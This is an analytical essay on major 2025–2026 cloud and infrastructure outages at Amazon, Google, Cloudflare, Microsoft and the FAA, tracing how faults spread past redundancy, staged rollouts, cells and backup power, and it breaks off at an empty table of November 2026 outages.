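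## Three cloud outages of 2025: faulty automation and data that reached every copy

Google, Amazon and Cloudflare published post-mortems of very large outages in 2025 that are far more detailed than most incident reports. Three famous outages can't show how common each kind of failure is, but readers can use these accounts to trace how a fault got past the spares that should have contained it.

### Amazon, October 2025: an empty address record

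DynamoDB is a database service that Amazon rents to customers and uses inside many of its other cloud services. To connect to it, a program first looks up the service's name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the numerical address of a machine to contact. Late on 19 October 2025, in Amazon's Northern Virginia region, the lookup stopped returning an address, so no program could open a new connection through the usual name.

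These addresses change constantly because Amazon often adds capacity or works around failed equipment. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, which distribute requests among the machines behind them. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two programs update the addresses automatically. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan listing which ones should receive traffic and how much. The Enactor reads the latest plan and applies it in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service.

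Amazon runs three copies of the Enactor in separate groups of data centres. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained the arrangement in a talk transcribed by Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. All three copies do the same work, so one healthy copy is enough. They take turns using a lock, a record showing which copy may make changes. Other Amazon teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but the Enactor has to work when DynamoDB is down, so Howard's team built its lock out of a DNS record. Each endpoint (a name through which customers reach the database) has its own lock, so two Enactors can work through the list of endpoints at the same time with different plans.

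On 19 October this led to the following sequence:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it. It met unusually long delays and had to keep retrying.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor took one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
4. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
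5. At the same time, the delayed Enactor reached the main regional endpoint and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and the endpoint lost all its addresses.
7. The deletion left the records in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply another plan. Engineers had to repair the records by hand.

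This was a race condition, a defect that causes harm only when events happen in a certain order. In Gray's terms it was a transient fault, which Tandem's backups usually survived by retrying the work. Amazon's spare Enactors were still running, but all three Enactors worked on the same DNS records, which the race had damaged. Retrying doesn't help once a transient fault has corrupted data that every copy shares.

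The outage probably would not have happened if the delayed Enactor had compared the plans' ages again at the moment it made the change, or if the clean-up had checked whether a plan was in use before deleting it. After the outage, the team built a formal model of the system, a mathematical description that a computer can search for dangerous sequences of events. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) reports that later changes to the original design introduced the race. Checking the design only once, before launch, would therefore have missed it.

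Surfing Complexity also points out that every mechanism involved was there to improve reliability: the spare Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the ability to return to an older plan. Running a single Enactor would have prevented the race, but one failed machine could then have stopped all updates. AWS has not published how many such failures the spares had covered for, so outsiders can't tell whether Amazon would have done better with one.

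AWS did not explain why the first Enactor was so slow. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* asked why, and whether an Enactor had ever fallen so far behind before. The post-mortem does not rule out failing hardware as the cause of the delay.

### Why Amazon's other services recovered later

Engineers took 50 minutes to trace the outage to DNS. According to Surfing Complexity, so many alarms were going off that they needed 15 minutes to find the one that pointed to the underlying problem. The plans also had long random identifiers, which suited the programs but, Howard said, slowed down tired people trying to tell the plans apart.

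| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | The regional endpoint loses its addresses |
| 12:38 am | Engineers identify DNS as the source |
| 1:15 am | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair tools |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the DNS records, and customers reconnect by 2:40 |
| 5:28 am | Customers can start some new virtual machines again |
| 10:36 am | New virtual machines receive their network settings without delay |
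| 1:50 pm | The virtual machine service, EC2, fully recovers |
| 2:20 pm | The last of the main disruptions ends |

The addresses were missing for two hours and 37 minutes, but the event lasted more than 14 and a half hours, so over 80% of it came after engineers had repaired the original fault.

EC2 took more than 11 hours longer to recover, and the delay began in the system that tracks its physical servers. A management program holds a lease on each server and renews it every few minutes with a check that needs DynamoDB. A server without a lease can keep running its existing virtual machines but can't accept new ones. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases across the region gradually ran out. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that new leases expired before it had finished. It kept requeuing the failed renewals and made no progress. Engineers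 had no written procedure for this situation. At 4:14 am, after several other attempts, they limited the incoming work and began restarting the program on selected machines, which emptied the queues.

A backlog of network settings then built up, so new virtual machines started but could not communicate properly until their settings arrived. Amazon's load balancers tested some of these machines too early, and the tests failed even though the equipment was healthy. The load balancers repeatedly removed equipment after a failed test and put it back after a later test passed. This overloaded the testing system and triggered an automatic takeover that removed still more capacity. At 9:36 am engineers switched off the automatic takeover, and the healthy equipment returned to service.

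Amazon's customer support site moved to another region as planned, but it still blocked legitimate customers from opening support cases. The cause was a program that supplied account details. The site could ignore this program if it stopped responding, but the program was not fail-fast and gave invalid responses instead of stopping.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the race before turning them on again. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer could remove during a takeover, to test EC2's lease recovery at large scale, and to slow incoming work when a queue grew too long. Only the first change addresses the original defect, but the others are at least as valuable because they would shorten recovery from many different faults.

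### Google, June 2025: a policy with blank fields

At Google Cloud, the shared component was data. A program called Service Control checks requests to Google's cloud services, for example to see whether a customer has exceeded a usage quota. Each region runs its own copy of Service Control and has its own policy database. All the regions still failed together, for reasons explained in Google's incident report, which is reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

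On 29 May 2025 Google added code for extra quota checks to Service Control. Staff released it region by region and saw no problem, because the faulty part ran only on a new kind of policy that nobody had yet created. On 12 June, at about 10:45 am Pacific time, such a policy entered the database with some fields left blank by mistake. Google (2025) described this change in a preliminary report as an invalid automated quota update. The database copied the policy to every region within seconds. Each copy of Service Control then tried to use a missing value, crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

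This fault was repeatable, so additional copies of the same program would also fail when they read the same data. Google ran a separate copy of the program and a separate database in each region, but it deliberately kept the databases' contents the same because a customer's quota applies worldwide.

The staff were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The new code came with a "red button", a switch that turned off the faulty check. The switch was ready to send out after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere after 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In one of the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the policy database, and recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

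Service Control lacked randomised exponential backoff, a standard protection against such overload. A program that uses it waits before trying again and roughly doubles the wait after each failure. The wait is partly random so that programs that failed at the same moment do not all retry at once.

Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), an archive of Google's status messages, shows that the last service to recover, one for running AI models, was not fully back until 6:18 pm, almost seven and a half hours after the trouble began. Google took about an hour to post its first public message because the outage had also stopped the systems behind its status page. Some customers got no warning from their own monitoring either, because it ran on Google Cloud.

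Google said the code lacked both error handling for the blank field and a feature flag, a setting that lets staff turn on new code for a few projects or regions at a time. Google claimed that a flag would have exposed the bug in testing, but only a test with a blank field would have done so. Even with a flag, Google might well have turned the feature on everywhere in the two weeks between its release and the bad policy, so proper error handling would have been the surer protection.

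Google promised both safeguards, along with gradual copying of global data and randomised backoff. It also promised that Service Control would let requests through if one of its checks failed. This seems sensible for quotas, since the worst likely result is that some customers exceed their limits for a few hours. But Service Control also helps to check that requests are authorised, and letting requests through without that check could expose customers' data.

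In 2016, Google's network engineers recommended staged rollouts, a red button and failing open. By 2025, Service Control had the red button, and its code went through a staged rollout, but its policy data did not.

### Cloudflare, November 2025: a file that was too large

Cloudflare has servers in hundreds of cities, which relay traffic between websites and their visitors, speed up delivery and block attacks. One of its products uses a machine learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The model needs a file listing the traits it uses, called features. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network so the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

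Cloudflare (2025) published a post-mortem on 18 November, the day of the outage. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing the permissions on a database, partly to make it more reliable. The change gave the query that built the feature file access to a second set of tables, so it listed many features twice. The query had never specified which set to read, because it had previously had access to only one.

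The servers set aside a fixed amount of memory in advance, enough for 200 features, and the bad file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare's figures are not quite consistent, because the model normally used about 60 features and doubling those would give only 120. The program detected that the file was too large but had no instructions for that case, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages.

The program stopped, as a fail-fast component should, but there was no healthy spare because every server had received the same file. Rejecting the file and continuing to use the previous one would have been better.

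Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of this program to a new one at the time. The new version crashed, so it became what Gray calls unavailable. The old version kept running but became what he calls unreliable. It gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away people.

The recovery was slow mainly because the symptoms were misleading:

- **11:28.** The first errors reach customers. (The text of the post-mortem gives 11:20.) An automatic test detects them at 11:31.
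- **11:32 to 13:05.** Staff investigate a storage service that depends on the failing program, and suspect a huge attack.
- **13:05.** They let two services bypass the new version, which reduces the damage.
- **13:37.** They are confident that the feature file is to blame.
- **14:24.** They stop sending out new files and test an older one.
- **14:30.** The older file is in place worldwide and most traffic flows again.
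- **17:06.** The last affected services are back to normal.

Cloudflare wrongly suspected an attack partly because the network kept recovering. Engineers were changing the database one part at a time, and each new feature file was good or bad depending on which part had produced it. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence, and some staff took this as further evidence of an attack.

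The permissions change was rolled out gradually, but this did not limit the damage because every file from an updated part of the database still went to all the servers. A staged rollout can contain a fault only if the output of the changed part also spreads gradually.

Cloudflare promised to check its own files as strictly as files from customers, to add more switches for turning off features worldwide, and to review how its programs responded to errors. Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, it had another outage. Engineers were protecting customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites, and used a switch of this kind to turn off an internal testing tool. The change reached every server within about a minute. Nobody had used the switch on the type of rule involved before, and doing so exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Cloudflare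 (2025) reported that the outage affected 28% of its web traffic for about 25 minutes.

This time only the old version of the program failed. The two versions had different bugs, which is how N-version programming is supposed to work. But Cloudflare used them for different customers, not as backups for each other, so the working version could not take over.

### February 2026: had the safeguards arrived?

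After the December outage, Cloudflare gave priority to a programme described in its *Code Orange* (2025). The programme was to extend the controls Cloudflare already applied to new software to configuration by the end of March 2026. On 20 February 2026, about five weeks before that deadline, another change disconnected some of Cloudflare's customers from the internet.

The customers had brought their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announced to other networks that it could deliver traffic for them. When a customer wanted to leave, staff removed its block by hand. Cloudflare considered this risky, so it wrote a task to remove the blocks automatically as part of the safety programme. According to Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, the task was supposed to query a database for the blocks awaiting deletion, but it named the option for this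 without giving it a value. The database program treated the empty value as if the option were absent and returned every customer's block, and the task began deleting them all.

Staff had tested the steps a customer would take, but not the task running on its own, and their test data did not reproduce the problem. The task started at 17:56 UTC. Staff noticed failures at 18:13 and stopped the task at 18:46. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, or a quarter.

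Stopping the task did not bring the blocks back. Many customers could announce their addresses again through Cloudflare's website, but for about 300 blocks the task had also deleted the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products, so engineers had to send those settings to every server again. The hosting service Laravel tried to restore its addresses at about 19:40, found the option locked, and was not fully connected again until 21:57 (Laravel, 2026).

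Cloudflare finished at 23:03, five hours and seven minutes after the task started. Its post-mortem gives the duration as six hours and seven minutes, apparently an hour too long.

The most relevant safeguards were not yet in use. Cloudflare was still building a system that would save snapshots of its settings, release changes gradually and return to a good snapshot if something went wrong. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, regarded this as unavoidable, since a known risk remains until the work to remove it is complete. That is a fair defense of the delay, but Cloudflare could have waited to automate deletion until it had a quick way to undo it.

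The February outage is therefore weak evidence about whether the safeguards would have worked. It suggests that a safety programme can add risk during its rollout, because it requires many changes to a running system.

### How fast faults spread and how fast people notice

In most of these outages, the fault had reached every copy before anyone could have reacted. All times in this table run from the start of the outage:

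| Outage | How fast the fault spread | Detected or under investigation | Cause found | Main fault stopped or bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2025 | All regions within seconds | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Amazon, October 2025 | At once, through one shared record | Not stated | 50 minutes | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Whole network within seconds of each bad file | 3 minutes | 2 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 2 minutes |
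| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Whole network in about 1 minute | 3 minutes | Not stated | 25 minutes |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | A quarter of blocks in 50 minutes | 17 minutes | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |

Google's staff could hardly have responded much faster, and every region still failed. Quicker detection would have shortened these outages but could not have kept them small. To keep an outage small, the change has to spread slowly enough for people or monitoring programs to detect a problem and stop it.

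The February outage is the only one of the five in which that happened. The task withdrew the listed blocks one at a time, averaging 22 a minute, and would have needed more than three hours to withdraw them all. If the pace was steady, about 370 blocks were gone when staff first noticed, so an automatic stop at that moment would have prevented two-thirds of the damage. Tuber and Trumic promised such a circuit breaker, to halt any process that withdrew addresses too quickly or too widely.

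Staged rollouts apply the same principle deliberately. Suppose a company has 40 regions and sends each new policy to one region every 30 minutes. If its staff detect a crash and stop the rollout within ten minutes, only the first region fails, but if they need two hours, four or five fail. The drawback is that a harmless policy takes almost 20 hours to reach the last region.

A staged rollout also makes faults easier to detect. Staff can stop a harmful change without knowing why it is harmful, once they see that machines with the change are failing more often than those without it. In November, Cloudflare spent more than two hours looking for a cause. If the feature file had gone to 1% of servers first, errors on only those servers would have pointed to the file within minutes.

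But a staged rollout catches only faults that appear during the rollout. Google's faulty code reached every region without causing trouble because nothing triggered it until two weeks later. The policy that triggered it should also have been rolled out in stages.

### Why configuration skipped the checks

Cloudflare already released new versions of its programs in stages, first to its own employees and then to a growing share of customers, starting with free customers. Each team defined in advance which measurements would count as failure, and the system could automatically return to the old version. Configuration changes went through a separate system that reached 90% of servers within seconds.

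The changes spread quickly for good reasons. Attackers change their methods quickly, and customers who block a hostile visitor want the block to work at once. Google's quotas have to match across regions. A new setting also looks less dangerous than a new program, because it only changes values that a tested program reads.

The outages at Google and Cloudflare show the flaw in that last argument. A new value can make a program run instructions that it has never run before, as Google's policy did in June and Cloudflare's off switch did in December. In each case the program had passed every check, but none of the checks had used the new value.

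Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needed to make near-instant changes. That seems right for the feature file, since a model using an hour-old list of traits would miss a few new bots, while the bad file stopped most of the network's traffic for hours. It is less clear for urgent security fixes, because each hour of delay leaves customers exposed. A company can keep a fast path for emergencies, but that path will be the least tested, and people will be using it in a hurry.

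Cloudflare's *code orange fail small complete* describes the safeguards the company had built by spring 2026. A new system, Snapstone, packages configuration changes, releases them in stages and reverses them automatically if errors rise. The original plan covered all production systems, but according to the final account, internal changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases". If a server can't read a new file, it now keeps the last good one. If it has none, it either lets traffic through without the check or blocks it, depending on which is safer for that product.

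Cloudflare also wrote programming rules that AI reviewers apply to all its code. One rule bans the instruction that crashed the servers in November. The company claimed that the rules would have blocked the code behind the November and December outages, which is plausible because each involved a well-known kind of mistake. The ban would not have caught the empty option in February's deletion task.

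### Going back to a working version

A rollback returns a system to an earlier version that worked. It is useful because engineers can do it before they understand the fault. All the companies had some way to undo a change, but how well it worked depended on what the fault had destroyed.

Google needed only to switch off a check to recover, and in November Cloudflare had an older feature file to restore. Amazon couldn't roll back as easily, because its clean-up had deleted the set of DNS records in use and left the records in a state that blocked further updates. A rollback would otherwise have been even easier at Amazon, since each plan was a complete set of records and engineers had only to point the name that customers used to an earlier set. In February, Cloudflare's deletion task had removed settings from the same database that engineers would have used to restore them. A rollback therefore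 requires an earlier copy that the faulty process can't alter.

People also need access to the controls during an outage. In November, Cloudflare customers who were not already logged in could not log in to change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare product that had failed. In both 2025 outages, the company's own security systems blocked some engineers from the repair tools. Cloudflare has since created backup ways into 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April 2026.

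Even a perfect rollback does not undo the effects of an outage. Amazon's DNS records were correct again by 2:25 am, but the expired leases and the queues took most of the following day to resolve.

### Dividing a service into cells

Ordinary spare machines can all serve any customer, so a fault that spreads among them affects everyone. A cell is a self-contained copy of a service that handles only some of the customers and shares as little as possible with other cells. If a service has 20 equal cells and a fault stays inside one, 95% of customers notice nothing. Cells limit how many customers each fault affects, though they don't make faults rarer, and they let operators stage a rollout cell by cell.

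In October, all of Amazon's regions ran the same Planner and Enactors with the same defect, but each region managed its own records, and the race condition damaged only those of Northern Virginia. Customers who kept copies of their tables in other regions could still use those copies, although they fell behind.

There was no such barrier inside the region. DynamoDB is itself divided into cells, as theburningmonk's *It wasn't DNS after all* points out, but the Planner wrote a single plan for the whole region to make shared capacity easier to manage. The separation between regions was also incomplete. Some customers of Redshift, Amazon's data analysis service, could not run queries anywhere in the world for an hour and a half because a defect made every region check their identity in Northern Virginia.

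Google's regions were separate in almost every respect, but they shared policy data, and that was enough to stop them all. Designers of cells have to look for anything that can write to every cell, including the tools that manage the cells.

Cells also cost money, because each needs its own spare capacity. Cloudflare has divided one of its main services, which runs customers' programs, into separate copies for different groups of customers. It releases new versions first to a copy that serves only free customers, and it started more than 50 such releases in one week in spring 2026. Free customers in effect test the software for paying customers, which is reasonable if they know about it.

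It is too early to tell how much these measures have helped. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), published on 3 December, lists only one Cloudflare outage, in February. That is encouraging, but the list covers only about seven months after the company finished its programme. Before November 2025, Cloudflare had gone six years without an outage that stopped most of its main traffic, with none of the new safeguards in place.

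## Three outages of late 2026: a hidden bug, mismatched routers and failed backup power

After their 2025 outages, Google and Cloudflare promised to release configuration in stages, as they already did with programs. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's e-mail service failed worldwide because of a change that Microsoft had released in stages over several weeks, beginning in July. The change had then run worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble.

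### Microsoft: a fix from July

Microsoft 365 includes the e-mail service Exchange Online and the messaging program Teams. Users reach these through gateway servers, which pass each request to the right service. In July Microsoft updated its gateway servers to fix an earlier problem, and in doing so introduced a latent defect, one that does no harm until particular conditions arise. The timeline below combines Microsoft's preliminary account, as reported in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), with the start and end times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026):

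| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 November | Nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity goes out of service |
| 12 November, about 01:20 | Teams has a failure, and its traffic moves to the gateway that Exchange Online uses. Single servers begin to fail in some regions |
| 16:20 | The e-mail outage begins, during peak hours in the United States |
| Before 18:20 | More than 80% of the gateway's servers have stopped responding |
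| 19:20 | Engineers have worked out that the high load comes from missing servers and not from extra traffic |
| 22:00 | Restarts and attempts to bypass faulty components have not worked |
| 13 November, 16:10 | Users can work normally again |

The defect made requests compete for locks, so many had to wait while one used shared data. In a simple queueing model where requests arrive at random and a lock is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average request takes 1 / (1 − *u*) times as long as it would with no queue.

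Suppose the lock on each server is busy 80% of the time at the daily peak, which makes requests take five times as long as on an idle server. Losing 14% of the servers raises the load on the others by about 16%. Their locks are then busy 93% of the time, and requests take about 14 times as long as on an idle server. If Teams then adds 8% more traffic, demand exceeds the lock's capacity, and the queue grows until the server stops responding. Only the 14% figure comes from Microsoft, but the example shows how a server that works well one day can fail the next after its load rises by only a quarter.

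Microsoft's traffic management sent the users of failed servers to healthy ones, which spread the overload. With 80% of the servers gone, each remaining server would have had to carry five times its usual share of traffic. Servers that engineers returned to service stopped again when traffic reached them, presumably because of the same overload.

This fault was transient because it depended on the load at that moment, but retrying on another server did not help. Each takeover moved the load to the next server and recreated the conditions that had stopped the first one.

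Microsoft had also divided its infrastructure into "capacity units", with gaps between them that should have confined a failure to one region. The gaps failed to stop the cascade because of what Microsoft called a separate issue. Such gaps are needed only when a failure spreads, so normal operation would not have revealed that they were broken.

Microsoft revised its account within a week. The final version of its *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, places the defect in a Windows configuration that Exchange Online used but standard Windows does not contain. It also attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance, which the preliminary version had described as an unrelated issue from the day before.

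The change affects counts of outage causes. Two days before the final version, Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, described two separate bugs, one of which had appeared the day before the outage. The newer bug seems to have been the maintenance. A count based on early news stories, as much of Gunawi and colleagues' data was, would have recorded two software faults and no planned work.

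### Why three months of use revealed nothing

Microsoft had load-tested the update, but only on older, less powerful servers, which were less prone to the problem. A more powerful server handles more requests at once, so more of them probably compete for the same lock. The tests therefore put less strain on the update than the live service would.

The defect did not show up in the live service either, because it appeared only when three conditions coincided: reduced capacity, the traffic from Teams and the North American peak. Microsoft regards even this combination as within normal operating limits, but it may be rare. To illustrate with invented figures, if maintenance removed that much capacity on one day in 20, and Teams moved its traffic on one day in 100, both would happen on one day in 2,000. Counting only weekdays, when the peak is highest, that is about once in eight years, and the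 chance of seeing the fault in any 100 days is under 4%.

If a thousand servers run for 100 days with the same busy hours and maintenance schedule, the service has had 100 trials, rather than 100,000, of any fault that depends on those conditions. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 / *n*. A record of 100 days without failure is therefore just about compatible with a worldwide outage every 33 days on average.

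The early stages of the rollout were even less informative. While only a few servers had the update, any that stalled would have passed their users to the many others running the old software. The failure could spread across the whole gateway only once most servers had the defect. By then few or no servers were without it, so engineers could no longer find the fault by comparing updated servers with the rest. Engineers are also unlikely to suspect a change made in July when an outage occurs in November.

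Google's bug of June 2025 had passed its rollout because the faulty code never ran, whereas Microsoft's faulty code ran every day. Running new code in the live service is therefore not a sufficient test unless the code also meets the worst conditions it will have to handle. A staged rollout catches faults that appear within days under ordinary load, and there may be many of these, but it offers little protection against faults that appear only under unusual conditions.

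A better test would have been to load the newest servers until they failed. Companies can do this in the live service by sending a few servers more than their share of traffic while the others are ready to take over. Each server can also reject requests beyond a fixed limit, so that some users get an error but the server keeps working for everyone else. In the example above, demand exceeded capacity by less than 1%, so rejecting a few per cent of requests at the peak would have prevented the collapse. The limit has to be below the load at which the locks jam, which can only be found by testing on the right hardware.

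### The FAA: one installation and a national shutdown

A day after Microsoft's outage began, work at a single site in Arkansas stopped most departing flights in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs American air traffic control, and its contractor L3Harris owns and manages the network that connects the control centres. Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026) reports that the network became unstable at about 3:30 pm Eastern time on 13 November at 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a nationwide halt, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 pm. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports that the disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days.

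L3Harris was replacing copper telephone lines with fibre, and old routers (devices that direct data through a network) with modern equipment. L3Harris (2026) said its investigation had found that two types of router were incompatible, and that the recent change of one line from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. The resulting "flooding" of messages overwhelmed the network.

The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a fuller account the next day. His testimony, as reported in NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), and the FAA's figures in *L3Harris Technologies*, by Burke (2026), give this sequence:

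1. On 21 October an L3Harris technician tried to install a new device at El Dorado, Arkansas, and failed.
2. The technician came back on 13 November. The main fibre line had a fault, which the technician did not know about, and the unstable connection kept the device from configuring itself.
3. The technician forced the change through.
4. This set off a cascade on a backup copper line, which sent a flood of signals into the network.
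5. The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and its older equipment became unstable.

A backup path existed, and in Bedford's account the flood of messages came through it. A second line keeps a site connected if someone cuts the first, but it does not protect the network from messages that the site itself produces, because both lines lead into the same network. The rate, 200 to 250 messages a second, is not high by modern standards, which suggests that the old equipment had little spare capacity.

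The FAA also had trouble with backups in September 2025, when a telecommunications failure stopped flights at both of Dallas's main airports for about five hours. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reports that the FAA blamed multiple failures in a telephone company's data service and said L3Harris had failed to make sure the redundancies worked.

Stopping the flights was arguably the correct response. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) reports Duffy's explanation that the overloaded routers had led to inconsistent information. When controllers cannot trust their data, it is safer to have fewer aircraft in the air. In Gray's terms, the FAA gave up availability to preserve reliability, much as a fail-fast processor does.

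The parties disagree about the cause, and each has an interest in how it is explained. L3Harris's statement did not mention the failed first attempt or the forced change. Bedford called the event a bad installation and a bad configuration that had exposed a design flaw. His agency supervises L3Harris, and the government is asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which made the new device, said it was not a router and had worked exactly as L3Harris configured it. HPE also said it did not make the router whose software needs changing. It may have meant the older routers, which came from Cisco. Cisco has declined to comment.

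The investigation is still under way. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) describes the bad installation as a preliminary root cause. Duffy's department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). Duffy also told senators that inadequate network monitoring had contributed, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*.

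The incompatibility was clearly not enough to cause the flood by itself. Another 68 such devices had gone into the network without problems, and Bedford said the flood needed three elements to coincide. But by the rule of thumb above, 68 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4%, so a rare combination could easily fail to occur in that many installations.

One bad installation can stop a whole country's flights, so even an excellent record may not be good enough. Bedford said that L3Harris had converted 3,700 lines from copper to fibre and had 1,500 left. If one conversion in 3,700 causes a national shutdown, the remaining 1,500 have about a one-in-three chance of causing another. That estimate rests on a single event, and the measures L3Harris has taken since should lower the risk. Still, it suggests that limiting how far the effects of a bad installation can spread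 would help more than making installations slightly more reliable.

### When varied equipment is safer

Engineers often recommend varied equipment because identical copies share the same faults. Separately written programs are meant to avoid the same problem. The FAA outage shows that variety can also cause problems. The old and new devices on the agency's network had to exchange messages as parts of one system, rather than serve as alternatives to each other, so a problem between them could disturb both.

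The number of combinations that engineers have to test grows quickly as a network adds types of equipment. With *k* types, there are *k* × (*k* − 1) / 2 pairs of different types, so two types make one pair and five make ten. If each of two types runs three versions of its software, the network contains six variants and 15 pairs. Each pair may work on a good line and fail on an unstable one, so the number of cases to test is larger still.

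Hardware variety also helped to hide Microsoft's defect. The company ran servers from more than one generation but load-tested only the older ones. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* notes that newer servers proved more vulnerable than those in the test laboratories.

The FAA case is weak evidence against deliberate diversity, because the network's mix of equipment came from replacing old parts gradually, not from an attempt to make it safer. Replacing them all at once would have been far riskier. A flood can also happen without mismatched equipment. In Facebook's 2010 outage, identical machines following identical instructions overwhelmed a database.

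Microsoft's two gateways are closer to what advocates of diversity have in mind, since Microsoft described them as independent and of different designs. When Teams ran into trouble, its traffic moved from one gateway to the other, and the wider outage began about 15 hours later. The different design may well have kept Teams running during that time. The wider outage happened because the second gateway already served Exchange Online and did not have enough usable capacity for both services.

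Varied equipment is safest when each type can do the whole job without the other, has spare capacity, and cannot flood the other with messages or work. If the types have to work together, each additional type is another possible source of failure. Old and new equipment must work together during a long replacement programme, but operators can limit how many messages a new device may send and test it on a deliberately faulty line before connecting it to the rest.

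### Google's London region: a power cut and a wrong check

The faults at Microsoft and the FAA spread through software and messages. Google's October 2026 outage began when a fault in an underground cable outside the building cut the main power supply to one of the three zones in its London region. A zone is a data centre, or a group of them, separate enough from the others that a local accident should stop only one zone.

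Google's backup power was switched on by a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that operates electrical switches. Such a controller normally has to check whether the voltage has fallen and whether the breaker connecting the building to the grid is open. If it connected generators while the breaker was closed, they would feed power into the damaged cable. According to Google's explanation, quoted by Haranas, the controller's logic was misconfigured and did not verify both conditions.

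Google's wording does not make clear whether the controller missed the power cut or misjudged the breaker. Power did not return at once, and services in the zone had problems for about six hours. Backup power had failed at the same step in Amazon's European outage of 2011, when a controller could not synchronise the generators. In both cases the designers had expected the physical fault, but it caused an outage because the equipment meant to manage the switch to backup power failed.

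Such logic is hard to test. Starting the generators by hand once a month confirms that they run, but does not test how the controller responds when the grid fails. A realistic test requires cutting mains power to a building full of working computers. Operators have good reason to hesitate, since a failed test causes an outage, but without one they will only learn whether the logic works during a real power cut.

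Royal Mail, the payments company Revolut, HSBC and Lloyds Bank were among the customers affected. This list does not show why they were affected. They may have kept some systems in only one zone, or had copies elsewhere that did not take over. Haranas names no customer that avoided disruption by using the other two zones, but successful takeovers seldom make the news.

Using several zones also costs money. If a customer spreads its work evenly over three zones and one fails, the load on each of the other two rises by half. They can handle this only if every zone normally runs at no more than two-thirds of its capacity. The customer has to either leave a third of its capacity idle or accept that the remaining machines may become overloaded, as Microsoft's servers did.

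### Drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

Zones protect against accidents that happen in one place. In March 2026, at the start of the war between Iran, the United States and Israel, drones hit several Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. Weeks later, drone activity disrupted its data centres in the region again, and customers had to move their work to Amazon sites elsewhere.

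This was a simple case of common-cause failure. The damaged buildings were all within reach of the same attackers, who could choose several targets and come back. No shared program or setting connected the buildings.

Spare sites give much less protection when a single event can destroy several of them. Suppose that each of three sites has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance of war each year, and that each site would then have a separate 50% chance of being destroyed. The chance of losing all three is 1% × ½ × ½ × ½, or one in 800. Each site's yearly risk has fallen to 0.5%, but the loss of all three is over a thousand times as likely.

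Gray had recommended a replica at a remote site with different surroundings, which would have helped here if the site had been outside the war. A customer in the Emirates who kept a second copy in Bahrain could still have lost both, even though they were in different countries. Different software at each site or better generator controllers would not have helped.

A burnt building may also take months to repair. Until then the remaining sites have less spare capacity and are exposed to the next strike. Customers can move their work afterwards only if a usable copy of the data has survived, so they need to have stored one far away in advance.

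Physical causes account for at least three of the ten outages on Haranas's list for 2026: the drone strikes, the London power failure and a cooling failure at an Amazon site in the eastern United States. Gunawi and colleagues found a similar share, one third, for 2009 to 2015. A journalist's selection of ten outages cannot establish how common physical causes are, but it suggests that redundancy has not eliminated them.

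### Did the November outages share a cause?

Microsoft and the FAA were not the only ones in trouble that week. Kerravala listed six outages in six days:

| Date | Organisation | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
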